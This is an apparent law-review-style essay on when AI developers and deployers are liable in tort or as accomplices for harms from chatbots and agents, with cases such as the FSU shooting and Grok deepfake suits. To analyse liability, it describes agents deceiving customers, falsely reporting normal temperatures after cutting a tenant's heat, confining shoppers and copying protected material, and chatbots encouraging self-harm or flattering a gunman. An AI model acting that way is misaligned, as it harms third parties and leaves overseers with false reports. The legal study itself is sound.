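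*Tarasoff* is an awkward precedent for suits against chatbot companies. The court relied on the relationship between therapist and patient, and on the standards of a profession that assesses dangerous people. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the same court declined to impose a duty to prevent suicide on pastors who had counselled a young man. A chatbot is arguably more like a pastor than a psychiatrist. The court also held in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) that there was no duty to warn when an offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. A Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence.

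British courts are even more reluctant to hold one person liable for another's deliberate wrong. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish case that English courts also follow, vandals started a fire in an empty cinema, and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable because nobody had told the owner about earlier break-ins and fires.

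### When a judge rules out the duty

American judges also protect some ordinary commerce by holding that the defendant owed no duty, which ends the case before a jury hears it. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns, because they were too remote from the shootings and the class of possible claimants was too large. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the makers of violent games and films owed no duty to the victims of a school shooter in Kentucky. Millions of people had played the games, and the court considered the boy's reaction too idiosyncratic to foresee.

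Ramakrishnan thinks that judges may need to dismiss many AI misuse claims early in this way, because even a mistaken threat of liability could lead developers to withhold useful capabilities. But Ramakrishnan would not give developers complete immunity for providing information. If a model gives a suicidal user information about methods, and the developer has not installed readily available monitoring that would have detected the user's distress, the family should have some chance of redress.

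The comparison with video games is only partly convincing. A game is the same for every player, and its maker never hears from the boy who is about to bring a gun to school, whereas a chatbot receives his messages and responds to them. A reference book is a better comparison for OpenAI, at least where the chatbot has only stated facts that anyone could look up.

### Crime or suicide as a superseding cause

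Even a developer that owed a duty and breached it may argue that the user's crime was a superseding cause. Courts once accepted this argument fairly readily when the crime was deliberate. Under section 449 of the Second Restatement, however, a crime does not relieve a careless party of liability if the risk of that crime was part of what made its conduct careless. For example, a hotel that fails to repair the lock on a guest's door cannot call a burglary of that room a superseding cause.

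In AI misuse cases, superseding cause therefore often adds little to the dispute about breach. If a developer was careless because its chatbot might help someone plan a shooting, a shooting is the harm it should have guarded against. The shooting would be outside the scope of liability if the developer's only failing was to store payment details insecurely, even if the gunman had a paid account.

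Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because the person chose it. California and many other states make an exception if the defendant's conduct caused a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse to die. Courts also make an exception when the defendant is a hospital or jail with a duty to look after the person. In the ChatGPT suicide cases, the families therefore have reason to show that the conversations worsened the user's condition. Section 449 may also help them, since self-harm is a well-known hazard of chatbots.

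### The Florida State University shooting

The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raise nearly all of these questions. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Her claims against the company include negligence, gross negligence, negligent entrustment and product liability (News4JAX, 2026). She also accuses the alleged gunman, Phoenix Ikner, of battery.

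In her *Complaint* (2026), Joshi alleges that Ikner, a student at the university, killed two people and wounded five (six, according to Fortune, 2026). She says he had talked to ChatGPT for months about his loneliness, suicide, political violence and earlier school shootings. He uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns, and ChatGPT identified them and explained how they worked. He asked how many victims would bring national coverage and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT answered that it was busiest at lunchtime on weekdays, and the shooting began just before noon on a Thursday. That day, he also asked what would happen if there were a shooting at the university, and what would happen to the gunman.

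Joshi alleges that ChatGPT never flagged Ikner's conversations for human review, although taken together they "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was planning to hurt people. She does not allege that OpenAI's staff knew about him. She also argues that the system could have connected the conversations, because it retained other details about him, such as his recent conversion to Christianity. ChatGPT did advise him to see a therapist, and twice gave him its standard suicide hotline response.

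OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesman said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", as quoted in Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026). The article adds that innocent people ask about assassination attempts, and that someone afraid of school shootings could easily ask what would happen after one.

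Each question looks fairly innocent alone. Together they are harder to explain away, especially when a student who has been asking about guns and school shootings asks when a particular campus building is busiest. But hindsight makes it easy to pick the relevant messages out of hundreds of conversations, some of them about homework and hairstyles.

Causation may be an even bigger obstacle. By Joshi's own account, the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner turned to a handgun, so ChatGPT's instructions for the shotgun probably did not contribute to the deaths. Ikner could have learned when the student union was busy by walking past it. Human review might have led to a warning, but he asked his most revealing questions on the day of the shooting, which left the police little time to find him. Joshi's best argument is probably that months of flattery and sympathy from ChatGPT emboldened him. If she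 can prove that, it does not matter how easy the facts were to look up. But the replies she quotes at length are factual, so she will need stronger evidence of encouragement.

In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one of the suits. According to Law360, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting. The first argument may be premature. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises when the defendant's conduct creates a generalised and foreseeable risk to others, and left the specifics of what happened to the question of proximate cause. Under that test, OpenAI did not need to foresee Ikner's plans if it could foresee that some users would plan attacks. The second argument is stronger because Florida has rejected *Tarasoff*, but it does not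 defeat the claim that ChatGPT actively helped.

Reese Gourley, a survivor of the shooting, also sued OpenAI in August (Cross 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). A widow suing over the shooting has answered OpenAI's free-speech defence by arguing that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). As of early December 2026, no ruling had been reported on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. Florida's attorney general has separately opened a criminal investigation.

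### When the company has been warned about a user

A developer's legal position is much weaker if it had reason to worry about a particular person. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a coder who teaches a youth to program. If the youth later commits online fraud, the victims should not normally be able to sue the coder, but perhaps they should if the coder had "very strong and particularized reason" to expect the fraud.

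The April 2026 stalking case is the clearest example so far. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes a suit by an anonymous woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to write false clinical reports about her and send them to her family, friends and colleagues. She alleges OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. The next day, a safety team member allegedly reviewed the account, which contained the names of people he was targeting, and restored it. She also says OpenAI did not act on an abuse notice she submitted.

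OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn issued an emergency order requiring the company to keep the account locked until a hearing in May and to give the woman's lawyers the chat logs. He did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent.

If her allegations are true, she can avoid most of the problems that Joshi faces. She was an identifiable victim, which brings the case closer to *Tarasoff*. She can also argue negligent entrustment, because restoring the account was a positive act by an employee who could see the warning signs. The precaution was also easy to take, since closing one account requires almost no effort from OpenAI and does not make ChatGPT less useful to anyone else.

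Notice is also central to the suits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention* reports that seven families sued OpenAI in April 2026. The families allege that the company flagged and banned the attacker's account months before the shooting but did not tell the police. Insofar as OpenAI had already withdrawn access, the families have to rely on a duty to warn, which is harder to establish than a duty not to help. If the conversations did not identify a victim, OpenAI can also cite *Thompson*. The ban is evidence both that the company took a precaution and that it recognised a danger.

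The North Carolina murder-plot suit of November 2026 appears to be similar to Joshi's. According to Law360's summary, the plaintiff blames OpenAI for putting engagement ahead of safety. That claim concerns how the company designed its safeguards, so the plaintiff need not show that anyone at OpenAI had heard of the woman who used ChatGPT. However, OpenAI would find it much harder to defend the alleged "personalized plan" to kill her husband as neutral information than the opening hours of a student union.

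Attackers are rare, so even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent users, which complicates any rule that a developer should have known whatever its system could have detected. Suppose that 10 out of 100 million users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging one innocent user in every 10,000. The detector would produce about 10,000 false alarms for 9 correct ones. Reporting every flagged user to the police would seriously intrude on innocent people and would probably swamp the police. A large company could, however, have employees read 10,000 conversations. A court could therefore reasonably require human review without requiring a call to the police each time, although any rule based on notice also gives developers some incentive not to monitor.

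### Letting the jury infer carelessness

The woman in the stalking case can point to a specific decision that went wrong, but many injured people will know only what the model did. The developer holds the evidence about how it trained and tested the model, and Ramakrishnan explains why the experts who could interpret that evidence may be unwilling to testify. Many independent testers used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. They also depend on the developers' voluntary cooperation for access to models.

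Ramakrishnan's behavioural malfunction doctrine is meant to solve this problem. If the plaintiff shows that a model behaved in a clearly wrongful way, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could find that the developer breached its duty without further evidence of carelessness. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation, and the jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

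The model for this is *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not show how it had happened, but the court reasoned that barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Under section 17 of the Third Restatement, a jury may infer that the defendant was negligent if the accident is a type that ordinarily results from negligence by a class of actors that includes the defendant. Some courts instead require the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan considers that version unhelpful for AI because control does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

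The argument for inferring carelessness from a flagrant malfunction is that it usually has one of two explanations, both of them careless. Either the developer failed to take a precaution that would have revealed a highly significant risk, or it knew about the risk and released the model anyway.

Ramakrishnan considers the objection that the doctrine would let plaintiffs win without investigating the company. Ordinary negligence suits expose internal documents, and the resulting reputational damage can deter a company more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make an injured person bear extra costs for the public's benefit. Plaintiffs also have good reasons to investigate, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase the damages. The Raine family, for example, has alleged that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o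 a day before a rival Google product.

A harder objection is that the inference may often be wrong. Barrels fall so rarely from well-run warehouses that one falling barrel is good evidence of carelessness. But a chatbot has so many conversations that even a careful developer's model may occasionally say something terrible. Suppose a careless developer's model does so ten times as often as a careful developer's. If half of all developers are careless and their models get equal use, about 91% of these incidents will come from careless developers. If only 5% are careless, the figure is about 34%, and the inference is probably wrong.

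This does not defeat the proposal, because the jury can decline to draw the inference and the developer can produce its test results. It does count against the stronger version, at least until courts know more about how often careful developers' models misbehave. Evidence of how often the model misbehaved would help in either version, since a single bizarre reply is weaker evidence of carelessness than months of nightly replies encouraging the same user's delusions.

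The doctrine is also less useful when the user was trying to cause harm. If someone spends a week devising prompts to get past a model's safeguards, the eventual failure is weak evidence of how careful the developer was. The model's behaviour may also not be clearly wrongful. A librarian who told Ikner when the student union was busiest, without knowing why he asked, would not have committed a crime or a tort. Joshi could rely on the doctrine for the alleged encouragement of Ikner's delusions, but probably not for the answers about lunchtime and guns.

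### Negligence in the heating case

In version A, where the landlord orders the agent to cut the heating to drive the tenant out, the confirmation step is useless because he would confirm the order. The tenant needs to identify another precaution, such as a minimum temperature that the landlord cannot override. The landlord's wrongdoing would not be a superseding cause, since abuse by landlords is one of the hazards the limit would guard against. Causation is less certain, because the landlord might have closed the valve himself if the agent had refused. The tenant's case against the deployer would be much stronger if an earlier tenant had complained that the same landlord was using the agent to force people out by cutting their heating. The claim is again weaker against the developer, which could argue that it was reasonable to leave temperature limits to the deployer.

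The Hand formula works best in version B. The landlord wanted lower bills, and there is no reason to think he would have agreed to leave somebody without heat. The missing confirmation step was therefore a breach that probably caused the injury. If the tenant could not obtain the figures, she could still try to reach the jury through the behavioural malfunction doctrine, because a human manager who cut off the heating and reported normal temperatures would clearly be acting wrongfully. A broken sensor would weaken that inference, just as it would weaken an inference of defect.

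In version C, the landlord tells the agent to get the tenant out by any means. To argue that a confirmation step would have prevented the harm, the tenant has to prove that the landlord would probably have said no, and the landlord's own words suggest otherwise. Still, people give reckless orders more readily than they approve specific injuries, and he might have hesitated if the agent had asked whether to leave an occupied apartment unheated in January. The tenant can avoid guessing by arguing that the agent should have refused any unlawful method of eviction, whatever the landlord answered. The companies could not easily call the landlord's order a superseding cause, because the danger of an agent that will do anything to carry out an order is that somebody will give it an order like this one.

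## Can there be an intentional tort when the intent seems to lie in the model?

Fraud and false imprisonment are torts only when somebody commits them deliberately, and negligence law mostly does not cover the harm they cause. If an AI agent defrauds a stranger or locks an innocent person in a shop, the victim may have no remedy, because the agent cannot be a defendant and the people who built or deployed it may not have intended either act.

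### Two ways to intend a result

In tort law, a person intends a result if he acts with the purpose of causing it or knows that it is substantially certain to follow. Purpose does not depend on how likely the result is. A poor shot who fires at an enemy from half a mile away intends to hit him, although he will probably miss.

Knowledge can establish intent even without ill will. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a garden chair just as a woman was about to sit on it, and she broke her hip. The trial judge found that he had not meant to hurt her. The Washington Supreme Court sent the case back because he would still have committed a battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

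The result a defendant must intend varies with the tort. For battery it is a harmful or offensive contact, and for false imprisonment it is confinement. Deceit, the tort of fraud, requires a false statement by a speaker who knows it is false or does not care whether it is true, and who intends somebody to rely on it. For intentional infliction of emotional distress, despite its name, recklessness is usually enough.

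Plaintiffs have good reason to prove intent because it makes punitive damages more likely and, in many states, prevents the defendant from reducing the award by pointing to the victim's own carelessness.

### Knowing that somebody will get hurt

A large developer knows that its model will hurt some users, so on a simple reading of the substantial-certainty rule, the developer intends those injuries.

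Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of suffering serious harm from it in a given year. The developer should expect about 100 injuries. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody gets hurt is about 1 in 10⁴³, so at least one injury is almost certain.

American courts do not accept this argument. A comment to section 1 of the Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm says the substantial-certainty test should apply only where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of potential victims within a localised area. A knife manufacturer can be sure some customers will cut themselves, but it does not intend the cuts. In *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson* (1997), a federal court in Maryland applied the same idea when a lorry driver who had shared a cab with a smoker sued the cigarette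 manufacturer for battery. The company may have known smoke would reach some non-smokers, but it did not know the smoke would reach him.

Without the limit, which can look like a favour to big companies, intent would depend mostly on how many customers a company has. A small rival whose chatbot is just as dangerous but has only 10,000 users would have about a 1% chance of hurting anybody in a year, so it would not intend any injury. If the large developer made its model ten times safer, it should still expect ten injuries, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 22,000. The large developer would therefore be committing intentional torts despite having the safer model, while the rival would at worst be careless.

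An intent test also leaves little room for weighing benefits against risks. An ambulance service knows that its vehicles will eventually hit somebody, but few people would call the collision a battery. Under negligence law, a court can ask whether the service drove faster than the emergencies justified.

The harder cases involve developers that know much more about their customers than a knife manufacturer does. Suppose a monitoring system identifies 40 users in crisis whom the model is encouraging to harm themselves, and each has a 5% chance of serious injury if nothing changes. Forty people are a small class, although they may live in 40 different towns. The chance that at least one is seriously injured is about 87%, which a court might well call likely rather than substantially certain. But a company that read those figures and did nothing would probably be reckless, and for several purposes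 the law treats recklessness almost as severely as intent.

### An identified victim in *St. Clair v. xAI*

Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, has a better claim to be an identifiable victim. She sued Musk's company xAI on 15 January 2026 (in a New York state court, according to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?*), and the case moved to federal court. She told Fortune (2026) that users of X, Musk's social network, were using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn pictures from her profile into sexual images. According to Newsday, she alleges that one of the original pictures showed her at 14, fully dressed.

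The users' intent is easy to establish because they asked for the images, and Grok did what they told it to do. On that view, the case is one of misuse. xAI has itself sued a user over Grok's output, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) describes. St. Clair instead sued on the theory that the image-making feature is a design defect and that xAI could have foreseen people using it for harassment, according to Dataconomy.

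To show that xAI intended the harm to her, and did not merely foresee harassment, St. Clair could rely on what the company knew. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that she says she asked publicly and privately for the images to come down and that xAI failed to remove them. If she proves this, she was someone xAI knew about, not an anonymous member of a large public. She would still need to show that xAI knew that, if it did nothing, more images or more distress from the existing ones were substantially certain to follow. Several users altering her pictures in the same few days would be good evidence of that.

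A plaintiff can also try to show purpose. In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies, alleging that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). A company that builds such a feature intends nudity. But a nude picture of an invented person, or of an adult who agreed to it, is generally lawful. The wrong is depicting people who did not agree. Without evidence that xAI wanted those pictures too, a plaintiff has to argue that xAI knew they would follow, which again depends on statistics.

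No court has decided any of this. The parties have mostly fought over where to hold the case. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that xAI sued St. Clair in Texas, saying that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York. She called the Texas suit "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. In the latest reported ruling, from July 2026, a federal judge in New York refused to pause the transfer of her own case to Texas while she asked an appeals court to stop it. The judge found that she had not shown her petition was likely to succeed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). The ruling was about venue and did not address xAI's liability.

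Other women have kept their proposed class action over Grok deepfakes in California, where a federal judge declined to pause it or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In Britain, Musk's company has denied liability to a lawmaker who sued over fake images of her, Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports.

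### Wrongs that nobody intended

Somebody asked for the pictures of St. Clair, but Ramakrishnan is more worried about cases in which no human wanted the wrong. Suppose a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a customer. The developer was careless because it never tested the agent for this tendency. The customer cannot sue the user or the developer for deceit, since neither meant to deceive anybody.

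Negligence does not help much either. It imposes a general duty to avoid injuring people and damaging their property, but a much narrower duty to avoid causing "pure economic loss", which is financial loss without injury or property damage. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a lender who relied on it lost money. New York's highest court denied recovery in negligence because the lender had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. Courts worry that one careless statement could otherwise produce claims from an unlimited number of strangers.

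Ramakrishnan illustrates the result with a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. A parrot escapes and starts making intelligent-sounding remarks about the markets, and somebody buys shares on its advice and loses money. The trader owes nothing, even if all this was foreseeable. The ordinary rules of negligence make no distinction between the parrot and a fraudulent sales agent, though most people would see a large difference.

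In Ramakrishnan's "detention bot" example, a shop owner installs an agent that identifies suspected shoplifters and locks the doors before they can leave. The agent malfunctions and detains a shopper who has done nothing suspicious. False imprisonment requires an intent to confine, and under most common-law authority, a person confined through carelessness has no claim.

This example seems weaker than the fraud bot. The shop owner installed the agent to confine people, and intending to confine one person can be enough if the defendant confines another. The shopper may therefore have an ordinary claim against the shop, which would have to show reasonable grounds for the detention. The gap remains if she wants to sue the developer, whose poor testing may have been the main cause of the mistake.

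In negligence, a plaintiff can usually recover for emotional distress alone only in special situations, such as narrowly escaping physical injury, watching a close relative die, or dealing with a mortician who mishandles a relative's body. Selling someone a product is rarely enough. In *Gupta v. Asha Enterprises* (2011), a New Jersey court held that a restaurant that served meat to vegetarians had no duty to avoid causing them emotional distress. A child who suffers severe distress after a sexual conversation with a chatbot does not obviously fit any of the exceptions.

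After her son's suicide, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies for intentional infliction of emotional distress, among other claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed that claim without permission to amend, although the product and negligence claims survived. The claim failed because of the conduct requirement rather than a lack of intent. Florida accepts recklessness, but it also requires extreme and outrageous conduct, which the court said typically means offensive physical contact. Garcia's son had talked to the characters only through his phone and other devices.

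Conway added that the claim would fail even if the conduct was outrageous, because it was directed at the son and his mother was not present. The order cites a Florida case in which parents who discovered that somebody had sexually abused their daughter could not recover because they had not been there.

The requirement of physical contact fits chatbots poorly, because a chatbot can cause severe harm without touching anybody. Applied strictly, the requirement would rule out nearly every such claim in Florida, however cruel the messages and whoever intended them. Other states need not take the same view. *Garcia* therefore left open whether a court could ever find the necessary intent or recklessness in a case about a model's output.

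### Doing without intent

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin regard AI programs as agents that act for people and create risks, but have no intentions of their own. Courts can already judge conduct without deciding what someone actually intended, by requiring reasonable care, imposing strict liability, or presuming that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their acts. Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards like these to AI programs instead of looking for intent in them. In practice, this means holding the people who design, deploy and use the programs to those standards.

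This works well for physical injuries, where the duty of care already exists. It is less useful to the fraud bot's victim, because a standard of reasonable care does not help a plaintiff to whom the developer owes no duty. *Ultramares* therefore remains an obstacle. Presuming intent would avoid it, but with a serious drawback, because the law would treat a developer as a fraudster whenever it should have foreseen a fraud. The small-class limit on substantial certainty would then have little effect.

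Ramakrishnan also disputes the premise, arguing that an agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals has an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. It makes little difference to the fraud bot's victim who is right, because the agent cannot pay damages either way and a court needs a reason to make somebody else pay.

### Treating the agent as an employee

One such reason comes from employment law. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for torts that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer was blameless. Anat Lior, in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), argues for applying the analogy to AI, and several scholars would make users and developers liable whenever a system does something that would be a tort if it were a legal person. In the fraud bot case, whoever counts as the agent's employer would have to pay the customer,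 because the agent committed the fraud while running the business.

The analogy needs more work if the agent was careless rather than fraudulent, because a court must then define carelessness for a machine. Mihailis Diamantis, in *Reasonable AI* (2025), explores a standard that compares the system's performance with a suitable baseline, which for a diagnostic model might be the error rate of competent doctors. Ramakrishnan objects that once most competent doctors use the same model, its errors become the baseline, and the model can hardly fall below that baseline. The right comparison is also unclear for an AI assistant that runs a house and burns it down.

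That is mainly a difficulty for negligent machines. For intentional torts, the scope of employment is a bigger problem. Suppose a user sends an agent to buy party supplies, and while doing so it defrauds somebody in an unrelated conversation. An employer would not normally be liable if an employee did that. And an agent no longer works for its developer once a stranger has downloaded the weights. Ramakrishnan compares such a developer to a charity that trains a wayward youth, who later commits a tort while working for somebody else.

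An even more basic problem is that vicarious liability makes a court judge the model when it should judge the company. A user might show signs of being suicidal in a conversation with one of a developer's models, then return a week later and ask a second model about tall buildings nearby. If the second model has no access to the first conversation, its answer may have been reasonable. The developer could still have been careless in failing to connect the two conversations, and its liability should not depend on which of its models the user opened. Plaintiffs could bring a negligence claim alongside the vicarious one, but if their case depends mainly on that claim, the employment analogy adds less than it first appears to.

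### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using an AI system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it, without making the system a legal person. A court would treat the system's pursuit of a goal, which they call goal-directedness, as a stand-in for intent, and its predictions as a stand-in for foresight. The court would judge care by the safeguards built into the system.

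The court would then place these findings in a causal graph linking the system to its developer, fine-tuner, deployer and user, and use the graph to divide responsibility. A related idea appears in Roman law, which held masters liable for some of the business dealings of slaves, who had no legal personality. The extent of the liability depended on what the master had authorised.

In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates a team of subordinate agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful and very general instruction, and the developer can say that it built a general-purpose tool. A record of the agent's goals, predictions and safeguards would help a court decide whether the user or the developer was at fault.

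It is much less clear that such a record can supply a missing intent. If goal-directedness is only evidence, it may show that the fraud bot pursued the customer's money, but the deceit claim still fails because neither the developer nor the user wanted the bot to do so. The claim succeeds if goal-directedness can stand in for a human's intent, but only because the court has treated a careless developer as a dishonest one. The law can adopt that fiction, and perhaps sometimes should, but the agent's persistence is not enough to justify it.

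*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), a companion article by the same scholars, argues that human and machine contributions can become "unmappable", meaning that nobody can reliably say which came from whom. For tort law, it recommends replacing the inquiry into causes with strict or no-fault schemes for particular enterprises and sectors. The scholars present operational agency as the more conservative path. Both ideas may be useful, but probably not in the same case, since a causal graph of who contributed what is of little use where the contributions cannot be told apart.

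### Borrowing the content of other wrongs

Under Ramakrishnan's own proposal, the model's apparent intention matters because the developer should have guarded against it. Courts would recognise a duty to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or crime if a comparable human did it. The fraud bot's victim could then sue for negligence. She would have to prove that the developer was careless, for example in its testing, but not that it intended to defraud her.

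This duty supplies the right to sue. The behavioural malfunction doctrine would then make carelessness easier to prove.

The duty is deliberately narrow. Because it is tied to outrageous conduct, it would cover a chatbot that sexually exploits a child but not a company that retires a popular model. A general duty to avoid causing distress could expose OpenAI to suits from users who grieved when it withdrew GPT-4o. The narrower duty could also extend, in a more limited form, to a testing firm that grossly failed to look for a model's fraudulent tendencies, even though such a firm is hard to describe as anyone's employer.

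O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues develop a related idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue for designing agents to obey human laws and consider treating agents, in some contexts, as capable of breaking those laws. This gives courts a more definite standard to borrow than a company's own usage policy. California and New York have taken a small step in this direction by requiring large developers to have safety protocols covering certain conduct by models that would be criminal if a human engaged in it.

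Ramakrishnan gives several reasons for the new duty. Leading developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour. People who deal with a persuasive agent rely heavily on its developer to take care. Developers are more closely connected to their agents than employers are to their staff, because they made the agents. Tests have already found deceptive tendencies in frontier models, so developers can hardly call fraud unforeseeable.

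The nearest precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee, although the loss was purely economic. The case helps less than Ramakrishnan suggests, because the court emphasised that the bank knew or should have known about this particular employee's past behaviour. A developer releasing a new model may have only a general worry that it could deceive people.

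Borrowing from intentional torts also means borrowing their mental elements, which is a more awkward problem. A sales agent might tell a customer that a business is profitable when it is losing money. If the agent had the accounts and concealed them, a human in its place would have committed deceit. If it made the figure up without any sign of noticing, a human's equivalent error might be an honest mistake. The customer loses the same amount in both cases, but a court would need logs and expert evidence to decide what the model "knew".

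Ramakrishnan's alternative avoids this by basing the duty on clear safety expectations held by consumers and third parties. But it is vaguer and could bring back the open-ended liability that *Ultramares* was meant to prevent.

Even so, this looks like the best of the four proposals. A mistake about the model's state of mind would do less harm here, because the developer is still liable only if it was careless. But courts may hesitate to create the duty themselves, particularly for purely financial losses, where they have resisted expanding liability for about a century.

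### Intent in the heating case

In version A, the landlord orders the agent to cut the heating so that the tenant will leave. He acts with purpose, and using an agent matters no more than using a timer would. He may not have wanted her to get hypothermia, but courts generally hold deliberate wrongdoers liable for a wider range of consequences than careless ones. The exact claim would depend on the state. Intentional infliction of emotional distress is one possibility, if the court does not insist on physical contact.

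The deployer in version A knew that some landlords would abuse the agent, but that knowledge alone does not mean it intended the injury. An earlier complaint about this landlord would narrow the potential victims to the tenants of one building, a small class in a localised area, but another incident would still be only likely, not substantially certain. The tenant would have a much better argument if an employee had read the order and let it go ahead. If the order was only recorded in a log that nobody opened, it is doubtful that the company had the required knowledge.

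In version B, the landlord wanted lower bills and nobody intended the cold. The tenant suffered bodily harm, so she can rely on ordinary negligence and does not need any of the four proposals. But suppose she had noticed the cold in time to avoid injury and spent $4,000 on a hotel. She could probably recover that from the landlord under the lease, but her claim against the deployer and the developer would be for purely economic loss.

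The tenant would do better to base the duty on the expectation that a heating agent will not secretly leave an occupied apartment without heat than to base it on fraud. The false temperature reports resemble fraud, but the tort of deceit protects people who rely on the lie, and the tenant did not rely on the reports if the agent sent them only to the landlord.

In version C, the landlord wants the tenant out and leaves the method to the agent. Wanting a tenant to leave is not a tort, since landlords can evict people lawfully. His intent depends on what he thought "by any means" would involve. If the tenant had paid her rent and had two years left on the lease, he may have known that no lawful means would work quickly. He looks at least reckless, and a jury could conclude from that knowledge that he was substantially certain the agent would do something unlawful to her, though perhaps not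 that it would use the cold.

Vicarious liability would make the claim against him simpler. The agent cut the heating to achieve what he had asked for, so the act was within the scope of its job, and the tenant would not have to prove what he expected. This argument is harder to make against the developer, which gave the agent no job in that building.

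## When does helping a user make a company an accomplice?

In version A of the heating case, the landlord is the obvious wrongdoer, but he used a service that one company built and another sold to him. Criminal law punishes people who help with someone else's crime, and tort law has a similar rule for civil wrongs. Under both rules, the helper must at least have known what the help was for, and often must have wanted the crime to succeed, so carelessness alone is not enough.

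### What makes someone an accomplice

A driver who takes a robber to a bank and then drives him away is guilty of robbery, even though the driver stayed outside. Lawyers call this complicity. The prosecutor must prove an act of help or encouragement and the required mental state.

An accomplice's help can be small, and the crime need not have depended on it. A lookout is guilty even if he never has to warn anyone. Causation is a major obstacle to Vandana Joshi's negligence suit over the Florida State University shooting, but it would matter much less if OpenAI were prosecuted as an accomplice of the alleged gunman, Phoenix Ikner. A chatbot that answers a criminal's practical questions has probably given enough help, so liability depends almost entirely on mental state.

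The *Model Penal Code* requires an accomplice to have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. Federal law is similar. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an accomplice must take part in the crime as something he wishes to bring about. Washington State's statute requires only knowledge that the help will promote or facilitate the crime. In England, under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of helping a crime while believing that the crime will happen and that the act will help. Acting reasonably is a defence.

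The difference matters most for businesses, which often do not care what their customers do. Suppose a shopkeeper sells a ladder at the normal price to a man who mentions that he needs it for a burglary. The shopkeeper gains nothing if the burglary succeeds. He may still be guilty in Washington, where knowledge is enough, but not in a state that requires purpose.

*People v. Lauria* (1967), a California conspiracy case, shows how courts distinguish knowing about a crime from intending to further it. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court held that this knowledge did not make him a party to their crimes. It would have been more willing to infer intent if he had charged them inflated prices, if the service had no legitimate use, or if they had made up an unusually large share of his business. The court also suggested that knowledge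 alone might be enough for a supplier who helps with a serious felony. If so, a company that knew a user was planning a murder could not defend itself by arguing that it had knowledge but no intent.

Under the civil rule in section 876 of the Second Restatement of Torts, a person is liable for someone else's tort if he knows that the other person's conduct is wrongful and gives substantial assistance or encouragement. The claimant does not have to prove that the helper's purpose was to further the tort. California courts require actual knowledge of the specific wrong, as an appeals court held in *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), so a general suspicion that a customer is dishonest is not enough.

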